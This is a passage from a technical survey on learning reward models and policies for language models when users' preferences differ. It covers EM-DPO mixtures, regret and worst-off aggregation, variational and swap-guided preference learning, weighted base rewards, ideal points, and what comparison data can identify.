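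*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) combines soft EM with direct preference optimisation. The method, EM-DPO, trains one policy π_k for each type. It uses β log(π_k/π_ref) as the type's reward, where π_ref is the starting policy, and weights each user's comparisons by γ_ik. The K policies start as identical copies, which would leave EM stuck as in the 50% example, so EM-DPO takes its initial assignment from K-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. Chidambaram et al. suggest that annotators' demographics or a language model's judgement might give a better start.

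They tested EM-DPO on 1,500 simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 survey questions. A simulated Mexican, for example, supported using the army against drug traffickers with probability 0.84, the share of Mexicans who did so in the real survey. They compared each answer with another option chosen at random. The table shows accuracy with four types, using the policy that worked best for each country.

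| Country | Share of users | Single policy | EM-DPO | Policies trained on known countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO raised accuracy most for Britain, the smallest group, but lowered it for Indonesia and Mexico. The unweighted average rose only from 73.0% to 73.5%. There was little room for improvement, since even knowing every user's country raised it only to 74.0%.

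Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the average reward difference between chosen and rejected answers. By this measure, EM-DPO beat even the policies trained on known countries, which they take as a sign that it found further structure within countries. But all simulated users from the same country drew their answers from the same percentages, so there were no lasting differences between them to find. A larger reward difference without a matching gain in accuracy may simply mean the policy is more confident.

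### Choosing the number of types

The fit to the training data can't determine the number of types, K. Adding a type never worsens the best possible fit, because the larger model can reproduce the smaller one, and a model with as many types as users can memorise each person's quirks. Park and colleagues bound how far the policies fall short of each user's best policy. One part of the bound shrinks as K grows, because users who share a type differ less, while another part grows because there are more reward functions to estimate from the same data. The best K therefore depends on both how varied users are and how many comparisons each one provides. This may explain why Aouad and colleagues found that EM did worse with three or five types than with two, although their 200 simulated personas all differed.

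The theorem doesn't specify how many types, K, a developer should use. Both of the 2024 studies with hard assignment fixed K at two. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values on validation data containing many answers from a small but diverse set of users. The reward difference peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend. They chose K = 4 for both the survey data and a second dataset, in which they had simulated only three personalities. A K chosen this way therefore works well enough for prediction but isn't a reliable count of the kinds of people in the population. Memory and computation also limit K, since memory use grows in proportion to K and computation grows at least as fast.

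### Small groups and people who fit no type

With too few types, a mixture model can merge a small group into a large one even when each user supplies plenty of choices. Suppose 48% of users pick short answers 90% of the time, 47% pick them 60% of the time, and 5% pick them only 10% of the time. A model with two types fits the data better if it separates the two large groups and puts the 5% with the 47% than if it separates the 5% from everyone else, which is the split a developer might want. The average loss per choice is 0.51 with the first split and 0.55 with the second.

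The model then predicts that members of the small group will pick the short answer 55% of the time, when they actually pick it only 10% of the time. The two large groups both prefer short answers and may differ only in how carefully they choose, so the model's two types separate users by consistency and don't capture the one real conflict of taste. A third type would solve the problem here, but adding a type for very few people improves the overall fit only slightly, and a developer who looks only at average accuracy could easily decide to leave it out. Using diverse validation users, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, helps if the developer examines the results for each user and has recruited people from the small group.

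Other people fall between types. Soft EM gives each user a probability for every type, but these probabilities express uncertainty about which single type the user belongs to, not a blend of tastes. In the earlier example, where the two types give an answer with probability 0.8 and 0.4, neither type describes someone who gives it 65 times in 100 well. The E-step still assigns type 1 a probability above 0.99, because type 1 fits better than type 2, and more answers like these would push that probability closer to 1. A developer can detect the poor fit by checking how well the assigned type predicts answers that the E-step didn't use.

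Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend types as an approximation that is routine in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems, and that is easier to interpret and to learn from limited data. This defence is fair when each user gives only a few answers, which may be enough to choose between two types but not to estimate a personal reward function. The main alternative is to describe each user by a continuous latent vector. Types still require suitable data. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one choice between two responses per user isn't enough to identify how preferences vary, but one choice among three can be under certain conditions.

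### From types to policies

The most direct use of a mixture is to train a policy for each type. The developer can then run the E-step on a few of a new user's choices, without retraining anything, and serve that user the policy for the most probable type. Before the user has made any choices, the developer can go only by how common each type is.

Sometimes everyone must share one policy. Chakraborty and colleagues then maximise the expected reward of the worst-off type, again with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. At each step, their algorithm finds the type with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and trains the policy on that type's reward function. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret. The regret of type k under policy π is

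R_k(π) = (expected r_k under type k's own best policy) − (expected r_k under π).

The two rules can favour different policies. In this example, the first and last policies are those trained for one type alone.

| Policy | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1's own | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Compromise | 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Type 2's own | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

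The worst-off rule selects type 1's own policy, since the lowest reward under that policy is 3. The rule would not lower type 1's reward by 1 even to raise type 2's by 5. The regret rule selects the compromise, which leaves each type only 1 short of its best reward.

The regret rule has an advantage when rewards are inferred from comparisons, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the rewards. Adding 5 to all of type 1's rewards doesn't change any predicted choice, but the lowest rewards under the three policies become 4, 7 and 5, so the worst-off rule switches to the compromise. Regret stays the same because the 5 cancels in the subtraction. Both rules still depend on the unit of reward. If type 1's rewards were ten times larger, type 1's regret under the compromise would be 10, and the regret rule would choose type 1's own policy. As with average rewards, people who answer more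 consistently have more influence on the result.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their shared policy on 50 prompts. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging them by each group's preferences. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won. In the 10:1 column, group B is the minority.

| Dataset and group | Worst-off rule | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
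|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The mixture's gains over the 10:1 policies are large for group B, but the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison because the mixture learned from equal numbers of users in each group. In that column, the gain is eight points for one group and less than three for each of the others. With 50 prompts, three points is only one or two answers.

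Park and colleagues place the worst-off rule at one end of a family of rules for combining the rewards r_1, …, r_N of N people:

(1/α) · log((1/N) Σ_i e^(α r_i)).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average reward, and as α falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest reward. A developer can use α to choose how much extra weight to give to those who are worse off.

They also show that the worst-off rule can reward dishonesty. In their example, annotators split a probability between two responses according to how much they like each. All but one give the first response 0.2, and the last gives it 0.6. The rule takes the lowest figure for each response, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to sum to one, so the first response gets one third. If the last annotator claims 0.87 instead of 0.6, the first response gets about 0.6, as they wanted, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues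 propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others. This would make honesty the best strategy, but it would be hard to impose on ordinary users. Sorting people into types offers some protection, because a lone annotator would first have to shift the model's estimate of a whole type towards their false answers.

To reduce the largest regret, Chidambaram and colleagues repeatedly raise the weight of types with high regret and train the shared policy on the reweighted comparisons. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary direct preference optimisation and 3.54 for an equal mixture of the four type policies. On the simulated personalities, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14 and 6.26. These figures measure regret against the policies that EM-DPO learned, so they don't count the losses of a small group to which EM-DPO never gave its own type.

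## Describing each user by a continuous latent vector

The entries of a latent vector can take any value, so it can describe a user whose tastes lie between two types, which a mixture model cannot do. The reward becomes a function r(a, z) of the response *a* and the user's vector z, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for each z. A mixture model is the special case in which z can take only K values, one for each type.

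### A user midway between two types

Suppose that type 1's reward for *a* is 4 higher than for *b*, type 2's is 1 lower, and a user's reward function is the average of the two. This user's reward for *a* is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 higher than for *b*, so the user picks *a* 82% of the time.

| Model | Predicted chance of picking *a* |
|---|---|
| Hard assignment to type 1 | 0.98 |
| Hard assignment to type 2 | 0.27 |
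| Soft mixture, each type equally likely | 0.63 |
| Latent vector with the average reward | 0.82 |

The soft mixture averages the two types' choice probabilities, but the user chooses according to the average of their rewards. A probability of 0.77 for type 1 would give the right prediction here. But on a pair where the reward differences are 1 and −4, the same user picks *a* only 18% of the time, and the mixture would need a probability of 0.23, so no single probability fits both pairs. Soft EM also would not stay at an even split. With more answers to questions like the first one, its prediction would move towards 0.98.

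The last row of the table assumes that some vector z gives exactly the average of the two types' rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of z, the midpoint between the two types' vectors does this. If the reward is computed by a neural network, the network has to learn the rewards for vectors between the two types, and it may learn them badly if the training data contain no users in between.

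### How variational preference learning works

Variational preference learning, from Poddar and colleagues, trains an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder turns a user's labelled comparisons into a distribution over the latent vector z, and the reward model scores responses given z.

1. A pre-trained language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. Poddar and colleagues compute these once and keep them fixed.
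2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each of the user's comparisons into one vector.
3. An attention layer, which lets the network weigh the comparisons against each other, merges these vectors into a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of z.
4. The program draws a z at random from this normal distribution.
5. A second small network takes z and the embedding of a new response, and outputs the reward.

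With Llama 2, z had 1,024 entries and the encoder saw eight comparisons per user.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each user's choices averaged over every possible z, just as a mixture model sums over its types. With a neural network this average has no workable formula. Poddar and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, which they can estimate from the sampled vectors. For a user with comparisons D, the quantity to maximise is

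E[log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))] − λ · KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | D) is the encoder's distribution, and E averages over vectors drawn from it and over the user's comparisons. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, that represents a user about whom nothing is known. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. At λ = 1 the formula is the true lower bound.

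For one entry of z with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence from a standard normal is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²), which is zero when m = 0 and s = 1. Moving the entry to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82λ, so the move is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction term by more than that. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising users by giving each one a remote point of their own. It also keeps users' vectors in the region that the prior covers, so a developer can draw a z from the prior and expect it to describe a plausible user.

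Poddar and colleagues rely on this to train one policy for all users. They draw vectors from the prior, score behaviour with r(a, z), and give the policy the same z as an input. To serve a new user, they run the encoder on that person's answers and pass the result to the policy. They trained policies this way only for simulated robots; in their chatbot experiments, they trained just the reward model.

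In those chatbot experiments, Poddar and colleagues also gave the second term little or no weight, setting λ to 0.0001 on a small synthetic dataset and to zero on UltraFeedback-P, their larger one. With λ = 0, random variation in z can only hurt the predictions, so nothing stops the encoder from shrinking its standard deviations towards zero. The width of q then no longer measures how uncertain the model should be about a user, and a vector drawn from the prior may not resemble any user's vector.

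### Choosing which questions to ask

In one of the simulated tasks, a robot tidies a kitchen for users who sort objects either by function or by material. Asking about an object that both kinds of user would put in the same place does not help identify which kind a user is. Poddar and colleagues therefore use mutual information to choose the questions whose answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most.

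For example, suppose a user is equally likely to be either of two types.

| Question | Type 1 picks *a* | Type 2 picks *a* | Information about the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types agree | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Both types waver | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| The types disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |

The second and third questions both produce an even vote, but only the third helps to identify the user. Mutual information is therefore higher for questions that divide users than for questions that every user finds hard.

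To apply this, the program samples many candidate sets of two to eight questions. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers (up to 2⁸, or 256) and computes the mutual information from the resulting normal distributions. It does this only once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their earlier answers. The calculation treats all combinations of answers as equally probable. That is wrong for a question on which nearly everyone agrees, and the method could overrate such a question if the rare answer strongly changes the encoder's output.

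In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions led to better policies than asking random ones. Poddar and colleagues say in one passage that choosing questions halved the number needed, and in another that about two chosen questions matched about eight random ones.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts with a robot that has already detected which features of a task its training data leave underspecified. The method uses this knowledge to correct the robot's prior and to direct the person's attention to those features during the comparisons. It suits someone who knows their goal when the data don't capture it, whereas Poddar and colleagues look for questions that distinguish between users.

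### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Differences in scale between users' rewards make it hard to train a shared policy on them. Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions that fit a preference equally well, one giving the two options 100 and 50 and the other 50 and 0. But these functions have the same scale and differ only in their zero point, since the gap between the options is 50 in both.

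A real change of scale would turn rewards of 100 and 50 into 50 and 25. This changes the Bradley–Terry probability from about 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² to about 1 − 10⁻¹¹, but no dataset could distinguish the two. When people answer consistently, as with a unanimous vote, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops and on how easily the network can enlarge them for a particular z. The simulated users in the maze task always preferred the position closer to their goal, which probably made the problem severe. Real users are noisier, so their choices do fix a scale, though in units of each user's own noise.

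The remedy is to replace each reward by a win probability, the average chance that this user prefers *a* to an option drawn from a fixed comparison set C:

R(a, z) = average over c in C of σ(r(a, z) − r(c, z)).

This is the Borda count again, computed separately for each user. Suppose three options have rewards of 100, 50 and 0 for one user and 4, 2 and 0 for another. If C contains the same three options, their win probabilities are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 for the first user and 0.79, 0.50 and 0.21 for the second. The two scales now nearly match, and each user's ranking stays the same.

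Win probabilities, like any Borda count, discard most of the rewards' information about how strong each preference is, so a low-income student's interest in the Pell Grant could never carry much more weight than another student's preference for short answers.

In the maze task, using win probabilities worked better than dividing rewards by their maximum, and dividing by their average failed badly. Poddar and colleagues attribute the failure to biased reward estimates. The underlying reason may be that the rewards have an arbitrary zero point, so their average can be near zero, which inflates the rewards when they are divided by it, or negative, which reverses their order.

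### Posterior collapse

The encoder can fail without any obvious sign through posterior collapse, in which it produces the same distribution for every user, usually the prior. The vector then contains only random noise, the reward model learns to ignore it, and the result is effectively an ordinary single reward model. Researchers have long known about this failure in variational autoencoders, the image and text models from which variational preference learning takes its structure. Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim identified it in preference learning in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

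They suggest two causes. It is hard to compress noisy choices between long texts into one vector, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also sees the full prompt and response, so it can predict many choices without z. These causes reinforce each other. Once the reward model ignores z, moving the encoder's output away from the prior no longer improves predictions, so the encoder can reduce its loss only by returning to the prior.

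Kim and Kim measured collapse by the share of active units, meaning entries in z whose mean varies noticeably from user to user. They tested variational preference learning on versions of UltraFeedback-P, in which each simulated user prefers the response that GPT-4 scored higher on one quality. With four qualities (helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness), they found no active units with either of two language models at any of three values of λ.

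With only helpfulness and honesty, the larger language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had about 91% active units at λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, but none at 3 × 10⁻⁷. Too strong a pull towards the prior can't explain this collapse, because it occurred at the lowest λ, where the pull was weakest. Even with 91% active units, when the vector varied from user to user, the model predicted choices no better than a single reward model.

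Poddar and colleagues had reported a clear advantage over a single reward model on their versions of the same data. They used different language models and set λ to 0. The data may also differ, since the single reward models in the two papers are not equally accurate.

### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim based their remedy on a test in which they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gave both users the same distribution, while a working one roughly reversed the sign of every mean and left the variances unchanged.

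Their method has three components:

- A guidance loss trains the encoder to show this mirror pattern. It is lowest when the means for the real and swapped users point in opposite directions and their log variances point in the same direction.
- A sequence of reversible transformations reshapes the normal distribution of z, so that it can have several peaks. Each step multiplies z by a scale and adds a shift. Information that changes sign under swapping affects only the shift, and information that doesn't change affects only the scale.
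- The reward model uses z to stretch and shift each entry of the response's embedding, where the original method simply appends z to the embedding. This lets the influence of z grow or shrink with the strength of the signal about the user.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B at λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶.

| Users | Method | Active units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | Single reward | – | 62.6% |
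| Two types | Variational preference learning | 91% | 62.7% |
| Two types | Swap-guided | 97% | 63.7% |
| Four types | Single reward | – | 57.4% |
| Four types | Variational preference learning | 0% | 57.1% |
| Four types | Swap-guided | 96% | 62.2% |

The method never collapsed in the main experiments and added little training overhead. It gained a substantial five points with four types, but only about one point with two. The gain also shrank when users supplied only two to four comparisons each, as is often the case for new users. With that few comparisons, the method reached 58.1% accuracy on four types using the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 56.9% for both other methods.

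Kim and Kim also removed components one at a time. On the larger model, the encoder still collapsed with the guidance loss alone, while the transformations alone gave 59.1% accuracy. Adding either the guidance loss or the new way of using z to the transformations raised accuracy to about 62.1%, nearly as high as with all three. The transformations therefore seem essential, while the other two components seem largely interchangeable when labels are clean. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels, the full method still reached 61.4% on the smaller model, but removing the new way of using z lowered accuracy to 58.1%.

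The mirror pattern is a training device and doesn't describe a real population. It pairs each user who prefers accurate, readable answers with one who prefers inaccurate, garbled ones, and hardly anyone has that second set of preferences. The simulated users also all belong to two or four types, so the results don't show whether the vectors correctly describe people who fall between types.

### Weighted sums of shared rewards

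A simpler design avoids the encoder. Every user has a list of weights w, and their reward is a weighted sum of B base rewards that all users share:

r_u(a) = w_1 φ_1(a) + … + w_B φ_B(a).

The idea comes from recommender systems. If 1,000 users each assign a reward to 1,000 items, there are a million rewards to estimate. If each user's reward is a weighted sum of five base rewards, they can all be calculated from 5,000 weights and 5,000 base scores. Chatbots can produce too many responses to list, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of base scores with a neural network that has B outputs, one for each base reward. The simplest version keeps a pre-trained reward model fixed and trains one new layer on top of it.

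Training uses the standard loss to fit the network and all users' weights jointly. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user first, so that people who label more don't dominate the fit. For a new user, they freeze the network and fit only that user's B weights. This problem is small, and because the loss is convex in the weights, any local minimum is also a global one. If the two types in the midway example serve as base rewards, weights of ½ and ½ give exactly the reward difference of 1.5.

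Bose and colleagues require the weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1, which makes it hard to represent people who share a taste but choose less carefully. Suppose the reward difference between two options is 4 for type 1 and −1 for type 2, and a user has type 1's tastes but is noisier, so their difference is 2. Halving type 1's weight would be correct, but the weights would no longer add up to 1. The model can fit the user's hesitation only by attributing some of type 2's tastes to them, here with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which give 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.

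*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared functions reward features and describes a general linear combination of them. In the paper's example, half of all people pick *a* 90% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. Always giving *a* matches people's choices 55% of the time, and knowing which half the user belongs to raises this to 85%. Knowing the user doesn't help if everyone has the same preferences, and the more flexible model generally needs more data. The paper also proves that collecting more answers from the same raters can't replace recruiting more raters when the model has to serve new people.

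The features need not match qualities that people would name. If the weights are unrestricted, replacing two features with their sum and difference doesn't change which user rewards the model can represent. Features for "concise" and "formal" therefore fit the training data no better than mixtures of the two.

A fit to a few answers can also be overconfident. The midway user picks *a* 82% of the time, so three answers on such pairs have a 55% chance of all favouring *a*. The best-fitting weights would then be 1 for type 1 and 0 for type 2, and the model would predict *a* with probability 0.98 for the next answer, just as hard assignment would. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that five answers from a new user are enough to beat a standard reward model on average, but some users will still get poor weights.

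*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and keeping a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. The paper combines weighted sums with the variational approach to represent uncertainty in the weights. In the example, a distribution centred on the middle of the range would keep three answers from pushing the prediction all the way to 0.98.

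### Ideal points

*PAL* (2024) represents each response as a point in a space and each user by their ideal response, a point in the same space. Users tend to prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces the idea to political science and psychometrics, which have long used ideal points to describe differences in people's preferences.

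Suppose answers differ only in length, and a user's ideal is 300 words. Measured in hundreds of words, answers of 100, 300 and 900 words are at squared distances of 4, 0 and 36 from the ideal, so the user ranks the 300-word answer first, the 100-word answer second and the 900-word answer last. A reward equal to a weight times the length would make every user want either the longest or the shortest answer.

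An ideal-point reward is still a weighted sum, with one extra feature. If x is the response's point and v is the user's ideal, then

−‖x − v‖² = 2v·x − ‖x‖² − ‖v‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The other terms are a sum of the coordinates of x, weighted by the user's ideal, and −‖x‖², which has the same weight for every user.

In one version of PAL, the user's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, and a neural network then maps ideal points and responses into a common space. If each user's weight is all on one prototype, the model sorts users into K types. In the length example, without the neural network, a user who weights prototypes at 100 and 900 words equally has an ideal of 500 words. Averaging the two prototypes' reward functions gives the same preferences, because the average of −(x − 1)² and −(x − 9)² is −(x − 5)² −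 16, where x is the length in hundreds of words.

A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so a user can want short answers about the weather and long ones about history. It scores a response by taking the dot product of the response's coordinates and the ideal point's. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own model, because the reward is again a weighted sum with fixed weights for each user. For a new user, both versions learn only the K weights.

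### Adapting from examples in the input

Large language models can often learn a task from examples in their input without changing their parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) apply this to rewards in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Their transformer receives a user's labelled comparisons followed by an unlabelled one, and predicts which option the user would choose in the unlabelled comparison.

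The analysis uses a simplified single-layer transformer and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. To estimate θ, the model multiplies each label (+1 or −1) by the feature differences in that comparison, averages the results, and multiplies the average by a learned matrix shared by all users.

This procedure can fail even with unlimited examples. Suppose the two options in each comparison differ by one unit in a single feature, and a user's weights on two features are 4 and 1. A reward difference of Δ gives an average label of tanh(Δ/2), so the averages are 0.96 and 0.46. Multiplying both by the factor that scales 0.46 to the correct weight of 1 gives only 2.1 for the other weight, instead of 4. On a later pair, *a* is one unit better on the first feature and three units worse on the second. The user's reward for *a* is higher by 4 − 3 = 1, but the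 model estimates that it is lower by 3 − 2.1 = 0.9.

Sun and colleagues conclude that even expressive transformers cannot adapt to unseen people from binary choices alone. Their theorem covers only the single-layer model, and the obstacle is that model's fixed matrix. In the example, an average label of 0.96 can only come from a weight of 4. With enough choices, ordinary logistic regression, the kind of fit that works for new users in the weighted-sum models, would recover both weights.

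They address this by recording how long people take to answer. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the reward difference Δ, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option. The average response time is then tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ), and dividing the average label by it gives 2Δ. A fixed matrix can recover θ from this ratio. However, the averages come from several people of the same type answering the same question, whereas a new chatbot user gives only one answer to each question.

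In a simulation with users unlike those in training, using response times raised the single-layer model's accuracy from 78% to 89% and that of GPT-2, an ordinary transformer, from 69% to 88%. For users like those in training, it lowered the single-layer model's accuracy from 94% to 88% and GPT-2's from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues also used an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of snacks. With 16 example choices, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people from 63% to 71%. Choosing between snacks is quicker than reading two chatbot answers, where response time also depends on reading speed.

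### What each method must learn for a new user

All these methods need some labelled comparisons from a new user, but they do different things with them.

| Method | Description of the user | What happens for a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | One of K types | Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type |
| Variational and swap-guided | Distribution over z | The encoder computes it; no parameters change |
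| Weighted sum of base rewards | B weights | An optimiser fits the weights; the base rewards stay fixed |
| PAL | K weights on prototypes | An optimiser fits the weights; the prototypes stay fixed |
| In-context adaptation | The comparisons themselves | The transformer reads them; no parameters change |

An encoder or transformer estimates a user's preferences immediately, but it learned from the training users how to interpret answers. Its estimate for someone unlike them can stay wrong however many answers that person gives, as in the example with weights of 4 and 1. Fitting weights takes a separate calculation for each user but approaches the best available weights as answers accumulate. Even the best weights can't represent a preference that none of the base rewards capture. If no base reward depends on spelling, a user who wants British spelling will seem to choose at random whenever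 two responses differ only in spelling.

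## What comparison data can and cannot identify

A mixture model or latent-vector model can fit a dataset well and still describe the wrong population, because a different population might have produced the same answers. Statisticians therefore ask what unlimited answers of a given kind would reveal. If two populations would give exactly the same answers, we cannot tell them apart by collecting more data or using a larger network. A property of the population is identifiable only if every population that fits the data shares it.

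### One pick from each person

Suppose that an unlimited number of people each make a single choice between two responses. A developer then learns the vote share for every pair and nothing more. The logistic function satisfies σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. So if half the population has a reward function r and the other half has the opposite, −r, the share of people who pick *a* over *b* is

½σ(Δ) + ½σ(−Δ) = ½,

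where Δ is *a*'s reward minus *b*'s under r. Chidambaram and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that single pairwise choices don't identify how preferences vary. The population is completely divided, but it votes like one in which nobody has a preference.

Opposing preferences partly cancel when the split is unequal. Suppose 60% of people have the reward function r and 40% have −r. On a pair with a reward difference of 2, the expected share of votes for the option r favours is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or 58%. If 20% of people had the reward function r and the other 80% were indifferent, the share would be 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 58%, and the two populations would match on every other pair too. A developer would want to treat them differently, because two-fifths of the people in the first population want the opposite of what the majority wants and nobody in the second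 does.

Replacing equal numbers of people who have opposite tastes with indifferent people leaves every vote share unchanged. If tastes spread out in all directions, as in a normal distribution, every taste has its opposite in the population, so many other populations would produce the same vote shares.

### Adding a third option

Now let each person choose the best of three responses. Suppose that a single feature describes the responses, with values of −1, 0 and 1, and that a person's reward for a response is this feature multiplied by their taste β. Half the people have a β of 2 and half have a β of −2. Everybody then gives the middle response a reward of 0 and the other two rewards of 2 and −2, in one order or the other, so the middle response wins with probability

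1 / (e² + 1 + e^−2) = 0.12.

If everybody were indifferent, the middle response would win 33% of the time. A single three-way question therefore separates the two populations, even though both split evenly on every pair. It also separates the 60–40 population, where the middle response again wins 12% of the time, from the population in which 80% of people are indifferent, where it wins 29%.

A three-way choice gives more information than a pairwise one because it links two comparisons made by the same person. Someone who picks the middle response prefers it to both extremes, and few people in a divided population do.

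Small feature differences show more exactly what the third option adds. If two responses differ by a small amount t in the feature, the vote share is approximately

½ + t·E[β]/4 − t³·E[β³]/48,

where E is the average over people. The later terms also contain only odd powers of β, so vote shares never reveal the average of β², which a developer would need to work out how much tastes vary. With three responses at −t, 0 and t, the share that picks the middle one is approximately

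⅓ − t²·E[β²]/9,

which does reveal it. Later terms in this formula contain the higher even powers.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem of this kind, which Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2012. It says that one choice among three or more options from each of unlimited people identifies the whole distribution of β, without assuming that the distribution is normal or has a fixed number of types. The theorem has four premises apart from logistic noise:

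- A person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and β is the list of that person's weights.
- The features of the responses vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the averages of the powers of β to determine its distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this.

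The independence premise is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to contractors at random. It fails when users write their own prompts because, for example, a student who needs financial help is more likely to ask about it. The first premise is a bigger limitation because the reward functions of language models are not weighted sums of features listed in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the extension to other reward functions open.

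They tested the idea on simulated users who chose between short phrases describing a personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase had a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. There were three types of user, and one type's trait weights were the exact opposite of another's. Each of these two types made up 30% of users, so their pairwise choices cancelled out and together this 60% of users seemed to choose at random. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table gives accuracy on new choices, with each type named after its highest and lowest weights.

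| Method | Open, outgoing and calm | Exact opposite | Conscientious and agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairwise choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Single policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Policies trained on known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts. Chidambaram and colleagues claim that three-way EM-DPO had the best accuracy throughout, but for the third type it did worse than both pairwise EM-DPO and a single policy. It was also far less accurate than the policies trained on known types. Identifiability means that unlimited data would be enough, but EM-DPO had limited data and may have settled on a poor fit. The experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its features take only three values instead of varying continuously.

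### When the features are unknown

Suppose instead that the responses are simply A, B, C and D, with no known features. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that are hard to tell apart. The names in the table show which tastes go together.

| Population | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| A-with-C | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| A-with-D | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

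If people always choose according to their ranking, both populations split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and everyone prefers either of A and B to either of C and D. Three-way rankings also match. For example, half the people in each population rank A, C, D, and the other half rank A, D, C. Each response also has the same distribution of ranks in both populations. A, for instance, comes first for half the people and second for the rest. A method that learned the marginal utility distributions perfectly would therefore give the same results for both populations.

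Comparison data with only one answer per person don't show whether someone who picks A over B would also pick C over D, which a developer needs to know to personalise a chatbot. Two answers from each person, linked together, are enough to find out. If everyone chooses between A and B and then between C and D, the linked answers distinguish a population where people who pick A also pick C from one where they pick D.

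Known features can settle the question without linked answers, but only if we assume how reward depends on them. Suppose response A is good and formal, B is good and casual, C is poor and formal, and D is poor and casual. If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of quality and formality, someone who prefers A to B must like formality and so must prefer C to D. This assumption rules out the population in which people who prefer A to B also prefer D to C before any data is collected.

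An assumption about noise can have the same effect. Suppose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and everyone's first, second, third and fourth choices have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the A-with-C population, A's reward is 2 higher than C's for everybody, so A beats C 88% of the time. In the A-with-D population, the difference is 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest, so A beats C 84% of the time, the average of 95% and 73%. Anonymous pairwise votes now differ between the two populations.

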